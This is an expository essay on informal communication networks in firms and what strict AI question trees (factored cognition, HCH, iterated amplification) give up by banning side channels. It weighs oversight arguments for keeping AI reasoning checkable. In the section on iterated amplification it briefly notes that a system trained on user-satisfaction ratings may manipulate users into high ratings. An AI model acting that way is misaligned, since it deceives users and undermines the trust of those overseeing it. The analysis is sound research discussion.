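# Informal communication networks in organizations, and what strict question trees give up by forbidding them

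## Organization charts, informal ties and question trees

Informal communication networks are the working and personal ties through which members of an organization share information and advice without being officially required to. They exist alongside the formal hierarchy, in which each person reports to one superior. Management scholars have studied how the two fit together since the first half of the twentieth century, mostly to explain how firms get their work done. In the late 2010s, some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, proposed splitting hard questions among many short-lived workers, each of whom may exchange messages only with the worker above and the workers below. Such a scheme has a formal hierarchy and, by design, no informal organization. If firms depend on ties that their organization charts leave out, a scheme that forbids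 those ties may fail in ways that the study of firms can help predict.

### Reporting lines and the contacts that cross them

In 1855 McCallum and Henshaw, in *New York and Erie Railroad diagram representing a plan of organization*, drew the railroad's offices as a branching tree, with the lines of track radiating from the office of the general superintendent. The diagram was a plan for reports as much as for orders. Rosenthal (2013), in *Big data in the age of the telegraph*, calls McCallum's design the first organization chart and considers it valuable because it clarified the flow of data to frontline managers.

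Mathematically, such a chart is a kind of tree. Everett and Krackhardt (2011), in *A second look at Krackhardt's graph theoretical dimensions of informal organizations*, define it as a network of *n* people with exactly *n* − 1 directed links, in which a path leads from one person, the root, to everybody else. Everyone except the root therefore has a single superior, which is how the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Krackhardt's Graph Theoretical Dimensions of Hierarchy* describes the structure. Any two people also have a closest common boss (one of the two, if that person already stands above the other), and the only route between them along the reporting lines goes up to that boss and down again. A tree directly links few of the possible pairs; with nine people, it links eight of 36.

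Real contacts differ considerably from this form. The executive Chester Barnard defined the term "informal organization" in 1938. Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, an article for managers, compared the informal organization to a central nervous system and the formal organization to a skeleton. They argued that the formal lines handle the problems that planners anticipate, but that people turn to contacts that skip whole departments when something unexpected comes up. *Dynamic Silos* (2021), a study of communication inside organizations during the Covid-19 pandemic, also warns that charts may not show how communication flows, and cites Blau's 1963 work on "water cooler" conversations.

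Sideways communication is not always informal, though. The textbook chapter *Informal Communication Networks* lists horizontal communication among the formal kinds, along with upward and downward. If a firm orders two departments to confer, their meetings are as official as any reporting line.

Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, compared Microsoft's full reporting tree with its email logs for May 2019, covering 196,832 employees and 24.6 million email links. They divided the staff into 88 teams, each made up of everyone below a manager two steps under the chief executive. In an average team, about 9 percent of pairs exchanged at least one email that month, compared with 0.2 percent of pairs from different teams. But a team member has far more possible partners outside the team than inside it, so all but one of the teams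 had more links to outsiders than among themselves. If the emails between teams had followed the reporting lines, each would have passed through at least one of the twelve managers who head the company's divisions. The balance is closer by volume of email, with 21 of the teams exchanging more mail inside than outside.

In *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks*, Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri (2025) used Microsoft data from 2022 and early 2023 to count the steps along reporting lines between people who were in contact. For people on the same level of the hierarchy, the average was 8.7 steps for instant messages and 10.5 for email. By comparison, two people with the same manager are two steps apart. These figures include group chats and mass mailings, so many of the ties involve no conversation. They are much better evidence of how far information travels outside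 the reporting lines than of how badly the recipients needed it.

### Splitting a question among workers who see little

Factored cognition means solving a hard question by splitting it into small ones, each answered by a worker who sees only a limited context. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that the person gets its answer immediately. If every copy has 100 assistants too, the second layer has 10,000 workers and the third has a million. No one works for more than 15 minutes or needs to know the whole problem. Ought wanted to find out which questions, if any, such a group could not answer.

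A worker in a question tree may see only a small part of the problem. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the worker at the top receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and an empty page. She asks for 300 × 5019, and the answer, 1,505,700, appears on the page. She asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. Then she asks someone to add those two numbers and another 5019, and replies 1,761,669. The worker who multiplied 5019 by 300 saw only that question. He did not know that the original question involved 351, or that a colleague was multiplying by 50. In a bigger tree, he could have split his own question too, and each worker would have combined the answers from the level below and passed the result up. When material is too long to fit into a question, such as a book, a worker can send a pointer, which is a reference that the recipient may open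 or pass on unread.

Removing the limit on the number of workers gives HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The AI researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* by describing a man named Hugh who can consult a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. In this basic form, a parent asks a question and gets an answer; other variants allow follow-up messages. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise statement he had of "a human's enlightened judgment" and as an ideal that real systems could only approximate.

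No one knows how much such a tree could do. A reader of paulfchristiano's post asked about one with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano thought this might be roughly enough to get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the workers could use pointers. The reader doubted it, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that messages in a tree run mainly up and down, so workers in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

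*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification as a way to train AI on tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where no single person can take in enough of the material to judge the result. Trainers who fall back on something easy to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, may end up with a system that manipulates its users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification instead gives a person several copies of the current model as assistants, so that the person never has to judge the whole design unaided. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask one copy which is more useful, another which costs more and a third what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers. The model then learns to produce in one step what the person and the copies produced together, and copies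 of the improved model serve as assistants in the next round.

Narrow contexts matter to this plan because they make thinking visible. Ought says the only concrete way it knows to turn deliberation into training data is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A later Ought tutorial chapter, also titled *Factored Cognition*, adds that people can then supervise the steps of the reasoning directly, whereas other methods let them supervise only the final result. Supervisors rely on the transcript, the full record of questions, answers and messages. Christiano and colleagues stored a transcript for every question that the person split up, listing each subquestion with its answer.

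Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and it learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split up the problems, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide messy real tasks, as the researchers acknowledge. They are optimistic because human organizations often do much better than any individual. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since the copies can work one after another and have no office politics. But people in organizations talk across reporting lines all day, which the copies do not do. The researchers left out the part of the model's network that would have let one question affect another, because questions "ought to be independent".

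### What a strict tree forbids

In a question tree, the worker who asks a subquestion is the parent, the worker who answers it is the child, and two workers who answer to the same parent are siblings. A strict tree is an arrangement in which messages pass only between a parent and its own children. A side channel is any direct path for messages between workers who are not parent and child, whether they are siblings or sit in different branches. (In computer security the phrase means a leak through physical traces such as timing, which is a different matter.)

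In a strict tree, one worker's result can still reach another if their parents pass it along. This happens in one of the toy problems in Christiano and colleagues. The model gets a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new place, and has to say where an item ends up after, for example, four moves. The parent asks one child where the item is after two moves, then asks another child where an item starting from that place would be after two more. The second child uses the first child's answer without being told where it came from. The relay works because the parent knows exactly what the second child needs.

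Ought also sent everything through the parent so that a worker's duty would fit into one sentence: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." When a worker can change something far away in the tree without going through a parent, its duty is less clear.

### Six workers and a date

Suppose a city council wants to know whether to renew its contract with a bus company. The root, R, has two children. P1 has to find out how reliable the buses were, and P2 has to find out what they cost. P1 asks A1 to list the cancellations, A2 to count how many of them fell between January and March, and A3 to find the worst routes. P2 asks B1 what a trip on those routes costs, B2 what the company spends on vehicles, and B3 what it spends on staff. The six workers at the bottom form 15 pairs, and in four of those pairs the workers depend on each other.

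| Pair | What the two need to agree on | Where their lines meet | Steps along the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A2 | How to write dates | P1 | 2 |
| A1–A3 | What counts as a cancellation | P1 | 2 |
| A3–B1 | Which routes are meant, and how to number them | R | 4 |
| B2–B3 | Who counts the mechanics' wages | P2 | 2 |

A1 finds four cancellations and writes them down with the day first: 10/02/2025, 03/04/2025, 02/05/2025 and 01/09/2025. Only the first, on 10 February, fell in the first three months of the year. P1 passes the list to A2, who reads the dates month first, as October, March, February and January, and answers "three". P1 concludes that winter weather explains most of the trouble. A1 and A2 each gave a sensible answer to the question they were asked, but neither question mentioned the date format. The list doesn't reveal the mistake, because no day in it is higher than 12.

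P1 could have prevented this by specifying a format in both questions. Otherwise, A2 could have sent back a query instead of a number, and P1 could have relayed it to A1. With a side channel, A2 could have asked A1 directly. The last two remedies work only if A2 suspects that something is wrong, or if A1 and A2 routinely check their answers with each other. Ought discusses a similar case, in which a worker who does not know which unit of measurement would be most useful looks it up in the record of the questions above theirs in the tree. This also works only if the worker realizes that the choice of unit is uncertain.

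The pair A3–B1 is harder. P1 knows A3's question and P2 knows B1's, but the only worker above both is R, who may never have seen a route number. A relay between A3 and B1 takes four messages and passes through three other workers.

### Five views and four questions

The oldest view is that workers avoid such failures by coordinating through informal ties. On this view, A1 and A2 would have settled the format in passing if left to themselves, and no plan can replace that kind of talk. Others agree that sideways links are necessary but think somebody should design them, for instance by appointing a go-between for A3 and B1. A third view, opposed to both, is that relays are enough, because whatever A1 could tell A2 can also travel through P1. Some defenders of the strict tree argue from oversight instead. They can accept that side channels would sometimes help but still reject them, because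 strictness keeps the work checkable. The remaining view is that a shared workspace, which all workers can read and write, is better than messages of any kind. A1 would post its list there, with a note on the format, for anyone who might need it.

These views differ on four questions. The first is whether whoever divides the work can foresee who will need to talk. If P1 can, it writes the format into both questions, and the case for side channels is much weaker. The second is what happens when one parent is the only connection between two workers, as R is between A3 and B1. The third is whether direct messages between workers help language-model agents or mostly add noise. The fourth is whether findings about people apply to copies of one model. Two clerks may well have learned to write dates differently, but two copies of the same model may share the habit, and then A2 would have read the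 list correctly without asking anybody.

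## The discovery of the informal organization

The view that workers coordinate through informal ties goes back to research at the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric telephone equipment factory outside Chicago that employed roughly 35,000 people. Researchers ran six studies there between 1924 and 1932. Franke and Kaul (1978) list one on lighting, two on the assembly of relays (switching devices for telephone exchanges), one on mica splitting, one on interviews, and a last one that followed a group of men who wired telephone equipment. The lighting and relay studies are famous because they gave rise to the "Hawthorne effect", the idea that people work harder when they know they are being studied, but the case for informal organization rests mostly on the wiring study.

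### What became of the Hawthorne effect

For decades, textbooks reported that output in the lighting study rose with every change, even when the researchers made the room dimmer. Nobody had analyzed the data formally, and most scholars thought they no longer existed. Levitt and List (2009) found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston, and published their analysis as *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*

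The factory's staff had changed the lighting on Sundays, when the plant was closed, so workers first saw each change on a Monday. Output jumped similarly on Mondays with and without a lighting change, because people produced very little on Saturdays. In the second round of the study, only one of the three rooms had experimental lighting, yet output rose in the other two as well. Levitt and List call the usual account "entirely fictional". They did find faint signs of a subtler effect. For example, output was 3 to 4 percent higher during experiments, but that difference disappeared when they compared only days from the same room and month.

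In the first relay study, which began in 1927, researchers put five women in a separate test room and varied their breaks and working hours. Output rose, and the researchers attributed the increase mostly to the women's relations with management and with one another. Levitt and List analyzed daily output from the first thirteen periods of the relay work and again found little support for a Hawthorne effect. Their results undermine the claim that attention alone makes people more productive. They do not affect the findings of the wiring study, which Levitt and List did not analyze and whose conclusions never depended on a rise in output.

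### Fourteen men in a wiring room

By the end of 1930, the researchers had interviewed more than 21,000 Hawthorne employees, and the interviews drew their attention to employees' work groups. Fritz Roethlisberger, one of the Harvard researchers on the project, wrote that employees found their relationships with coworkers so satisfying that they did "all sorts of nonlogical things" to belong (Harvard Gazette, *Rethinking work beyond the paycheck*, 2011). In November 1931, the team began to watch one group closely to see how it controlled its members.

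The group consisted of fourteen men in what the researchers called the Bank Wiring Observation Room. Nine wired banks of telephone switches, three soldered the connections and two inspected the result. This time the researchers changed nothing and only observed for about half a year, during which output stayed the same. *Relay Assembly Test Room* (2009), a short history of the studies, attributes this partly to an unspoken agreement among the men not to exceed what they considered a fair quota. Their pay depended on output, so the agreement cost them money in the short run, but they feared the company would cut the pay rate if they produced more.

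The men also broke company rules to help each other. *Management and the Worker*, Roethlisberger and Dickson's (1939) book on the project, describes wiremen and soldermen who traded jobs, and men who helped colleagues with their wiring. Through these arrangements, the men worked out a second division of labor among themselves.

Roethlisberger and Dickson concluded that the plant had a formal structure and an informal one. The formal structure was the pattern of relations set by the company's rules and policies, and the informal structure was the pattern people actually formed as they worked together. According to *Management & the Worker*, a guide to their book from the podcast Talking About Organizations, they also identified an ideological structure, and held that the informal and ideological structures both worked differently from how management intended.

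The wiring room is good evidence that a small group can develop and enforce its own rules, but much weaker evidence that those rules helped the work. The researchers had no similar group that followed the company's rules, so they could not measure how the job trading and mutual help affected output. An observer's presence may also have changed the men's behavior, although one might expect the men to hide their rule-breaking from an observer rather than display it.

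The study also revealed a weakness in the reporting lines. The department's supervisors needed their orders to pass down intact, and they needed accurate information about the work to pass up. Their authority ensured that orders went down, but Roethlisberger and Dickson saw that nothing forced anyone to pass information up. When bosses asked questions, members of a clique gave the same answers, whether or not these were true. A parent in a question tree is in a similar position, since its only information is what its children report.

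### Barnard's argument that hierarchy needs informal ties

Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell telephone company from 1927 to 1948, and *The Functions of the Executive* (1938) draws on his experience there rather than on any experiment. For Barnard, a formal organization exists wherever at least two people deliberately coordinate what they do. *The Theory of Informal Organization* (Isomura, 2020) summarizes his definition of informal organization as the aggregate of human interactions. It arises wherever people have personal contact and has no common purpose, but it does have common results, such as customs and a shared language. In the bus example, an agreed way of writing dates would be one of these results.

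Barnard gave informal organization three functions:

- **Communication.** People can pass on opinions, hints and suspicions that would force somebody to make a decision if they appeared in an official report.
- **Cohesion.** Personal ties keep people willing to contribute, and the opinion of the group supports the authority of those in charge.
- **Personal integrity.** In informal dealings nobody is giving orders, so people keep their self-respect and a sense that they are making their own choices.

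Barnard argues that formal organization cannot do without informal ties because it needs communication, a common purpose and people who are willing to serve it. An executive cannot order people to be willing. In his theory, people accept an order as authoritative only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organization's purpose and their own interests. Everyone also has a "zone of indifference", a range of orders that they accept without asking whether the superior has the right to give them. Informal opinion helps to keep that zone stable, because colleagues disapprove of someone who challenges ordinary orders. People also have to be in contact before they can agree on a purpose. Informal ties depend on formal organization in turn, because people form new ones when they work together formally.

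Much of this concerns motivation. If workers do as they are asked anyway, the arguments from cohesion and self-respect are much weaker. Only the communication function bears on whether A3 and B1 can settle which bus routes they mean. Barnard offers a manager's judgment on that point, which deserves some weight, but he does not test whether official channels could have carried the same information.

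Barnard regarded some sideways coordination as formal. *On the Significance of Lateral Organization In C. I. Barnard's Theory* (Mano, 1995) brings together later essays in which he divided formal organizations into "scalar" ones, which are hierarchies, and "lateral" ones, such as the wheat market, in which the parties coordinate by agreement or contract and nobody is in command. He thought a large hierarchy could handle very complex work only if its leaders could split the work into fairly simple groups with fairly simple relations between them. Where a great many activities depend on each other at the same time, he wrote, scalar organization "may be impossible", whereas free agreement had succeeded on a wide scale. For a question tree, this means the difficulty comes from the number of connections between subquestions, and making the tree bigger does not remove it.

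The founders saw informal ties as a support for hierarchy, but Chisholm (1992), in *Coordination Without Hierarchy*, argued that such ties can replace it. He studied public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, where some thirty-five organizations ran buses, trains, ferries and other services, most of them independently. Critics called the system chaotic and wanted to merge the agencies. Chisholm objected that they had seen that the agencies depended on each other and assumed that, without a single authority, nobody was coordinating them. He credited the Hawthorne studies as pathbreaking and argued that informal arrangements could coordinate the agencies. However, he developed his theory while collecting the data, so the Bay Area is better seen as an illustration of it than as a test. He also accepted that some conflicts reflect real differences of interest, which no organizational design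 will resolve.

### A rule against consulting colleagues

The closest historical case to a ban on messages between siblings comes from the sociologist Peter Blau's book *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955). *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* describes sixteen agents in a federal law-enforcement agency who investigated firms and wrote reports on whether the firms were complying with the law. A report could lead to legal action, so it had to take the proper form and account for many regulations. The agents were often unsure what to do. The agency expected them to ask their supervisor and officially forbade them to consult one another, which ruled out consultation between all 120 possible pairs of agents.

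The agents consulted one another anyway. *Social Behavior as Exchange* (Homans, 1958) draws on Blau's account to explain why. The supervisor who answered their questions also rated their work, and the ratings affected their chances of promotion. An agent who asked the supervisor for help was admitting that he could not solve the problem himself. He could ask a colleague without that risk. The supervisor usually tolerated the practice.

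The agents avoided the official route even though it was open to them and the supervisor may well have known the answers. They were reluctant to ask because the person who gave advice also judged their competence. An agency could in principle have dealt with that by appointing an adviser who didn't rate anyone. This makes the case less damaging to strict question trees than it first appears, especially if AI workers have no comparable fear of the boss.

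Blau saw each consultation between colleagues as an exchange. The agent who asked got help with his case, and in return he acknowledged that his colleague was better at the work. The colleague gained prestige but gave up time from his own cases. One agent told Blau that he liked giving advice because it was flattering to have others come to him.

An expert who already had plenty of prestige gained little from one more request, and each further interruption was a greater burden. Repeated requests also wore down the asker's self-confidence and standing in the group. The less competent agents therefore consulted the experts less often than they needed to. They took their other questions to colleagues of about their own ability, usually in pairs or threes. These colleagues gave worse advice, but the agents could help them in return.

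The resulting network had a few experts whom many people consulted occasionally, along with small sets of partners who consulted each other often. Nobody had designed it, and it did spread the load, but it also sent some of the hardest-pressed agents to people who knew little more than they did. Blau (1964) later analyzed consultation in terms of supply and demand in *Exchange and Power in Social Life*. He argued that if newcomers arrive who need advice and the experts have no time to spare, more people will form partnerships and help each other, and he reported data that supported this prediction. An informal network can also close off paths that no rule forbids, because, as Blau noted, status differences restrict communication within the group once they harden.

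Blau believed that the advice allowed agents to do better work than they could have done alone. That is plausible, since he asked both the supervisor and the agents to rate the agents' competence, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely, which suggests that the experts were more than popular. But Homans reports no comparison with agents who obeyed the rule, so he gives no measure of how much better the reports became or how much time the experts lost. The agents also needed each other for a different reason than A1 and A2 do. An agent consulted a colleague who knew more about regulations, and a good reference book might have replaced many of those conversations. A2 needs to know a particular choice that A1 has made, such as how A1 wrote the dates, which a reference book would not contain.

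### Quotas and outsiders

Critics can use much of this evidence against informal ties. The wiremen used theirs to hold down production as well as to help each other, and they hid the truth from management. Groups also treat some members worse than others. Talking About Organizations describes a junior clique at the back of the wiring room whose members handled the tougher jobs and complained more. In Blau's agency, one or two of the best agents refused to give advice, and their colleagues had little to do with them and did not much like them.

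Homans reviews laboratory experiments that show how such pressure can build up. In one by Stanley Schachter, group members at first talked more to someone who departed from the group's standards, to change his mind. When that failed in the most close-knit groups, they talked to him less, and those who had rejected him most strongly talked to him least. In another, by H. B. Gerard, groups discussed an industrial dispute and predicted its outcome. Gerard had told some groups that their members would like each other very much, and others that their members would not particularly like each other. Among people who strongly disagreed with their group, 44 percent of those told to expect strong liking later moved toward the group's opinion, compared with 9 percent of the others.

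Some of that difference reflects a general readiness to change, because people in the first condition were also more likely to move toward a paid participant who argued against the group (25 percent compared with 8). Even so, the result suggests that if several workers discuss an answer before they each check it, they may agree partly because they want to get along.

Roethlisberger and Dickson replied that managers should try to understand informal groups instead of simply fighting them. They recommended special managerial posts for studying the human side of the plant and finding the causes of dissatisfaction. Western Electric introduced counseling and training for supervisors because of the research. Harry Braverman, a later critic, thought this approach missed the point because the studies had uncovered a conflict of power between classes. On that reading, the quota was a sensible defense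 against a rate cut, and a believable promise not to cut the rate would have done more than counseling.

Barnard's more basic reply was that people who work together always form personal ties and a formal organization depends on those ties, so an executive has to live with their drawbacks and try to keep them useful to the organization. That answer works for a factory manager, who could not have stopped fourteen men in one room from talking. But the designer of a question tree can stop workers from talking by giving them no way to reach each other. Informal ties are therefore not inevitable in a question tree, and the founders' case for them has to rest on the claim that the work needs them.

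## What maps of advice, trust and communication networks show

To test that claim, researchers have to find out who talks to whom, and whether the work gets worse when people talk less. Roethlisberger and Dickson's team watched fourteen men in one room, but a whole company is too large to watch, so most later researchers have surveyed employees or counted messages in company logs. They map the results with a dot for each person and a line for each tie.

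### From a questionnaire to a map

Krackhardt and Hanson recommend mapping three networks separately, because the same person may be central in one and almost alone in another.

| Network | What employees are asked | When the map is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whom they go to for help at least once a week | Before routine changes, or to find the source of political conflicts |
| Trust | Whom they would tell about a concern in confidence, or recruit to support an unpopular proposal | During a major change or a crisis |
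| Communication | Whom they talk to every day | When productivity is low |

Researchers try the questions on a small group first, because employees at some companies find questions about friendship intrusive. They also promise that immediate colleagues will not see the answers. The Advisory Board Company's *Organizational Network Mapping* (1996), a guide for managers, adds a scale for how often people are in contact, from 0 (never) to 5 (daily or more). A computer program then draws the map.

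The guide compares one research and development department's organization chart with its network map. On the chart, a senior executive called Thomas is above five managers, and Rosa is a secretary. But Rosa ranks among the top three of the department's sixteen people on all five of the guide's network measures, including control over the flow of information. The chart divides the staff into five work groups, but their contacts form only three clusters.

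Surveys depend on accurate answers, but some employees claim to talk to everyone in their department every day because they are afraid of offending colleagues. Krackhardt and Hanson therefore advise managers to discount any tie that only one of the two people reports. This rule can also discard evidence of a real problem. In one bank branch they studied, many tellers reported talking to their supervisor about work every day, while the supervisor reported talking to only half of them. Krackhardt and Hanson concluded that information was going up to her but not coming back down, and the tellers confirmed this.

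Logs don't depend on anyone's memory, and they cover the whole staff. But they miss corridor conversations, and a mass mailing may show up as a tie, as in the Microsoft data from section one. Without reading the messages, a researcher also can't tell a request for advice from an invitation to lunch.

Both methods usually map only ties within the company. One bank manager saw on a trust map that a loan officer had no ties to colleagues, and decided the bank could replace him with someone cheaper. The map did not include the bank's largest client, with whom the officer had a close relationship.

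A gap on a map may also be deliberate. In one of the Advisory Board Company's hypothetical examples, a man named Edward is the only route to a database. The database contains sensitive information, so the restriction is sensible and a manager would be hasty to give more people access. Defenders of the strict tree could make much the same argument about its missing links.

### Why Tom Harris could not lead the task force

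Krackhardt and Hanson's main example, with names changed, is a Californian computer company run by David Leers. Its field design group, which designed and installed office systems, brought in the most revenue. When Leers began putting more money into other divisions, members of the group worried about losing their privileged position. Leers set up a task force from all divisions to plan the company's strategy and chose Tom Harris of field design to lead it. Harris had been there for eight years, and his colleagues respected his work. The first meeting went well, but within two months the members were deadlocked, each promoting their own agenda.

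Harris was central on the advice map because many employees relied on him for technical help, although he had only one tie on the trust map. Leers had chosen him to lead the task force because of his expertise, but the job mostly required getting rivals to compromise. The members did not trust Harris to take their ideas seriously or look after their interests, so they defended their own divisions.

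Leers did not want to embarrass Harris by removing him, so he appointed a second leader, Bill Benson, who was central in the trust network and already worked well with Harris. He told the staff that the job was too big for one person in the time available. Within three weeks, members were talking more openly, and over the next two months they made real progress on a strategy.

Leers also learned from the maps that he had misjudged the position of Jim Calder, the head of field design. He thought Calder was at the center of his group's trust network, but Calder was on the margin and regularly told people they were stupid. Calder himself saw almost no trust among the group's members. Leers moved him to an elite team that worked on specialized problems for sophisticated clients, and promoted John Fleming, who was central in the trust network and influential in the advice network. The group's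 performance improved over the next quarter.

The story illustrates well why expertise and trust need separate maps, but it is weak evidence that acting on the maps caused the improvement. It comes from consultants describing their own method, and they had no similar company without the changes for comparison. It also has limited bearing on question trees, because Harris failed when the members had divisions to protect, and a worker who exists to answer one question has nothing similar to protect. For A1 and A2, the advice and communication networks matter more than the trust network.

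### What a map cannot establish

Engineers talk much more to people who sit near them. Allen, Tomlin and Hauptman (2008) report in *Combining organisational and physical location to manage knowledge dissemination* that the probability of two engineers communicating regularly falls with the square of the distance between their desks, so doubling the distance cuts it to about a quarter. Yet even neighbors are unlikely to talk regularly unless they have some other connection. Companies also tend to seat people near those they work with, so distance may not explain all of the difference.

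It is also hard to tell cause from effect in studies that link communication to results. Krackhardt and Hanson compared 24 branches of a bank whose managers had ordered everyone to communicate more. The most profitable branches did not have more ties, but branches where people at all levels talked in both directions were 70 percent more profitable than those where communication between superiors and staff went one way. Perhaps two-way talk raised profits, or perhaps supervisors in successful branches were under less pressure and had more time to listen.

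Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, recall a similar finding from Bell Labs, where Kelley and Caplan began studying in 1986 what set star performers apart. The stars were no cleverer than their colleagues, but they had built networks of people they exchanged ideas and help with. These networks may explain why they did so well, though people may also be more willing to help someone who is already a star.

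A researcher can separate these explanations only if something other than the workers' own choices decides who talks to whom. Three studies, in a sales office, a police force and Microsoft, have come close to this.

### Sales agents with a worksheet and a sandwich

*Workplace Knowledge Flows* describes a four-week experiment that Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues ran in the summer of 2017 at a firm whose agents sell television, phone and internet packages to callers. The firm assigns calls at random, so all agents face similar customers, but an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 70 percent more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

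The researchers gave each of 653 agents in two offices a randomly chosen partner, and assigned the agents to four groups according to their manager:

- In the meetings group (158 agents), partners filled in a worksheet about their recent calls, discussed it and wrote down each other's answers. Later in the week they could continue over a free lunch.
- In the incentives group (135 agents), partners competed against other pairs for prizes worth about $50 a person, based on how much their joint sales improved. Nobody told them to talk.
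- The combined group (174 agents) had both the meetings and the prizes.
- The control group (186 agents) had partners, but neither meetings nor prizes.

Another 83 agents, in an office 600 miles away, knew nothing about the experiment and served as a further control.

Revenue per call rose by 24 percent in the meetings group and by about 13 percent in the incentives group, relative to the controls. Adding prizes to the meetings made little difference. Twenty weeks after the experiment, agents who had held meetings were still selling 15 to 20 percent more than the controls, but the gain from prizes alone had disappeared. The published version, *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Saouma, Stanton and colleagues, 2020), gives a more conservative figure of over 15 percent for the average gain from meetings.

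Such a lasting gain suggests that agents learned something, rather than just trying harder for a month. Agents with a high-performing partner improved the most, and high performers improved only when paired with each other. In more than 70 percent of the pairs that met, the worksheets recorded specific advice, such as which products to sell together or how to handle a credit check. A Hawthorne effect is unlikely to explain the gain, because the local control group knew researchers were watching and still sold no more than the distant office.

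This is strong evidence that talk between peers can raise output. It is weaker support for informal organization, because the agents had always been free to ask each other for advice and rarely did. They had idle time between calls, could identify the best sellers, and estimated on average that contact with one would raise their sales by 12 percent. One described an "intimidation factor", which resembles the fear of looking incompetent among Blau's agents, but it kept people from approaching colleagues rather than a supervisor. The knowledge began to spread only after managers told people to meet and gave them questions to discuss.

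Like Blau's agents, though, the partners passed on skill. Each agent sold alone, and no sale depended on how a colleague had handled another call, whereas A2's count depends on A1's list.

### When the police could also ask in person

The work of Greater Manchester Police is closer to the bus example, because one worker finishes what another has started. A call handler questions the caller and describes the incident in a computer log. A radio operator reads the log and sends an officer. Sometimes the log is unclear. At other times it includes so much detail for detectives and other staff that the operator has to search for what matters. Asking the handler can be quicker, but the handler can't take the next call while answering questions.

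*Face-to-Face Communication in Organisations* (Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier, 2020) covers nearly a million incidents from November 2009 to December 2011, when the call handlers and operators were spread over four buildings. A computer gave each call to the next available handler in any building, while the location of the incident determined the operator. The two were in the same room in about a quarter of cases, and neither had any say in it.

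When they were, officers arrived about 2 percent faster, and handlers took 2.5 percent longer to become available again. The median response time was 20 minutes, so the gain was roughly 24 seconds.

Nobody recorded the conversations, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations for the faster responses. Handlers did not spend more time on logs for operators they could see, or write longer opening summaries, which suggests that better logs were not the reason. In January 2012 the force moved all handlers into one building and the operators into two others, and pairs that had shared a room lost their advantage. This suggests that the advantage did not come from some pairs working especially well together. Response times were also shorter when the same two people sat closer together. The evidence that conversation was the cause is good, though the researchers acknowledge that some of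 their tests were too weak to be conclusive.

The effect varied a lot between incidents. For those that handlers classified as violent crimes, about a tenth of the total, the separation in 2012 increased response times by 8 percent, or about a minute at the median. Being able to talk seems to have mattered little for most incidents and considerably more for a few urgent ones. A test of side channels that measured only average performance could easily miss this difference.

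Handlers and operators in different buildings could still send each other electronic messages, so the study does not measure the effect of banning direct contact. The 2 percent is the benefit of adding in-person conversation to a written record and a direct electronic channel. A strict tree would remove the electronic channel as well, so it could lose more. But some of the benefit may have come from speech or from seeing the other person, neither of which matters to a program that exchanges text. Battiston and colleagues could not separate these from the advantage of quick questions and answers.

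### Microsoft sends everyone home

In March 2020, Microsoft told its employees to work from home. *The effects of remote work on collaboration among information workers*, by Yang, Holtz and colleagues, uses this change to study how remote work affects communication. Because the pandemic was changing people's habits at the same time, the researchers compared former office workers with employees who had already worked from home. They took the change in the existing remote workers' behavior as the effect of everything except remote work, and subtracted it from the change among former office workers. This is convincing only if the pandemic affected both groups similarly. The two groups' habits had moved in parallel beforehand, but school closures, for example, could still have affected them differently.

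Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about 25 percent of its earlier level. Groups became more tightly connected internally, and people added fewer new contacts and dropped fewer old ones. Total hours in meetings and calls fell by 5 percent, while unscheduled calls, email and instant messages increased. Some of the additional messages may have replaced in-person conversations, which the logs did not record.

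Employees were still free to write to anyone, but ties between groups weakened while those within groups grew stronger. This suggests that if A3 and B1 were people in different departments, they might not use a channel that was open to them. Yang and colleagues expected the change to make it harder to share new information, but they measured communication rather than output, so they did not show that anyone's work got worse.

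### Asking a chatbot instead of a colleague

Many employees now ask AI systems questions they used to ask coworkers. FM magazine's *Employees increasingly consult AI, not coworkers* reports a global survey in which 74 percent of regular AI users said they did this. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, found the same shift when it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude. About half reported no change in how their teams collaborated. The answers weren't anonymous and an AI company's staff are not typical employees, so the study's descriptions are more useful than its percentages.

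Fear of looking foolish is probably part of the reason. The University of Amsterdam's *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work* describes a study of more than 400 new employees at various stages of settling in. Those who were keen to stand out as competent were more likely to ask colleagues for help, while those who feared looking incompetent found AI a safer alternative. The agents in Sandvik and colleagues' study might also have found a chatbot less intimidating than the best seller in the office.

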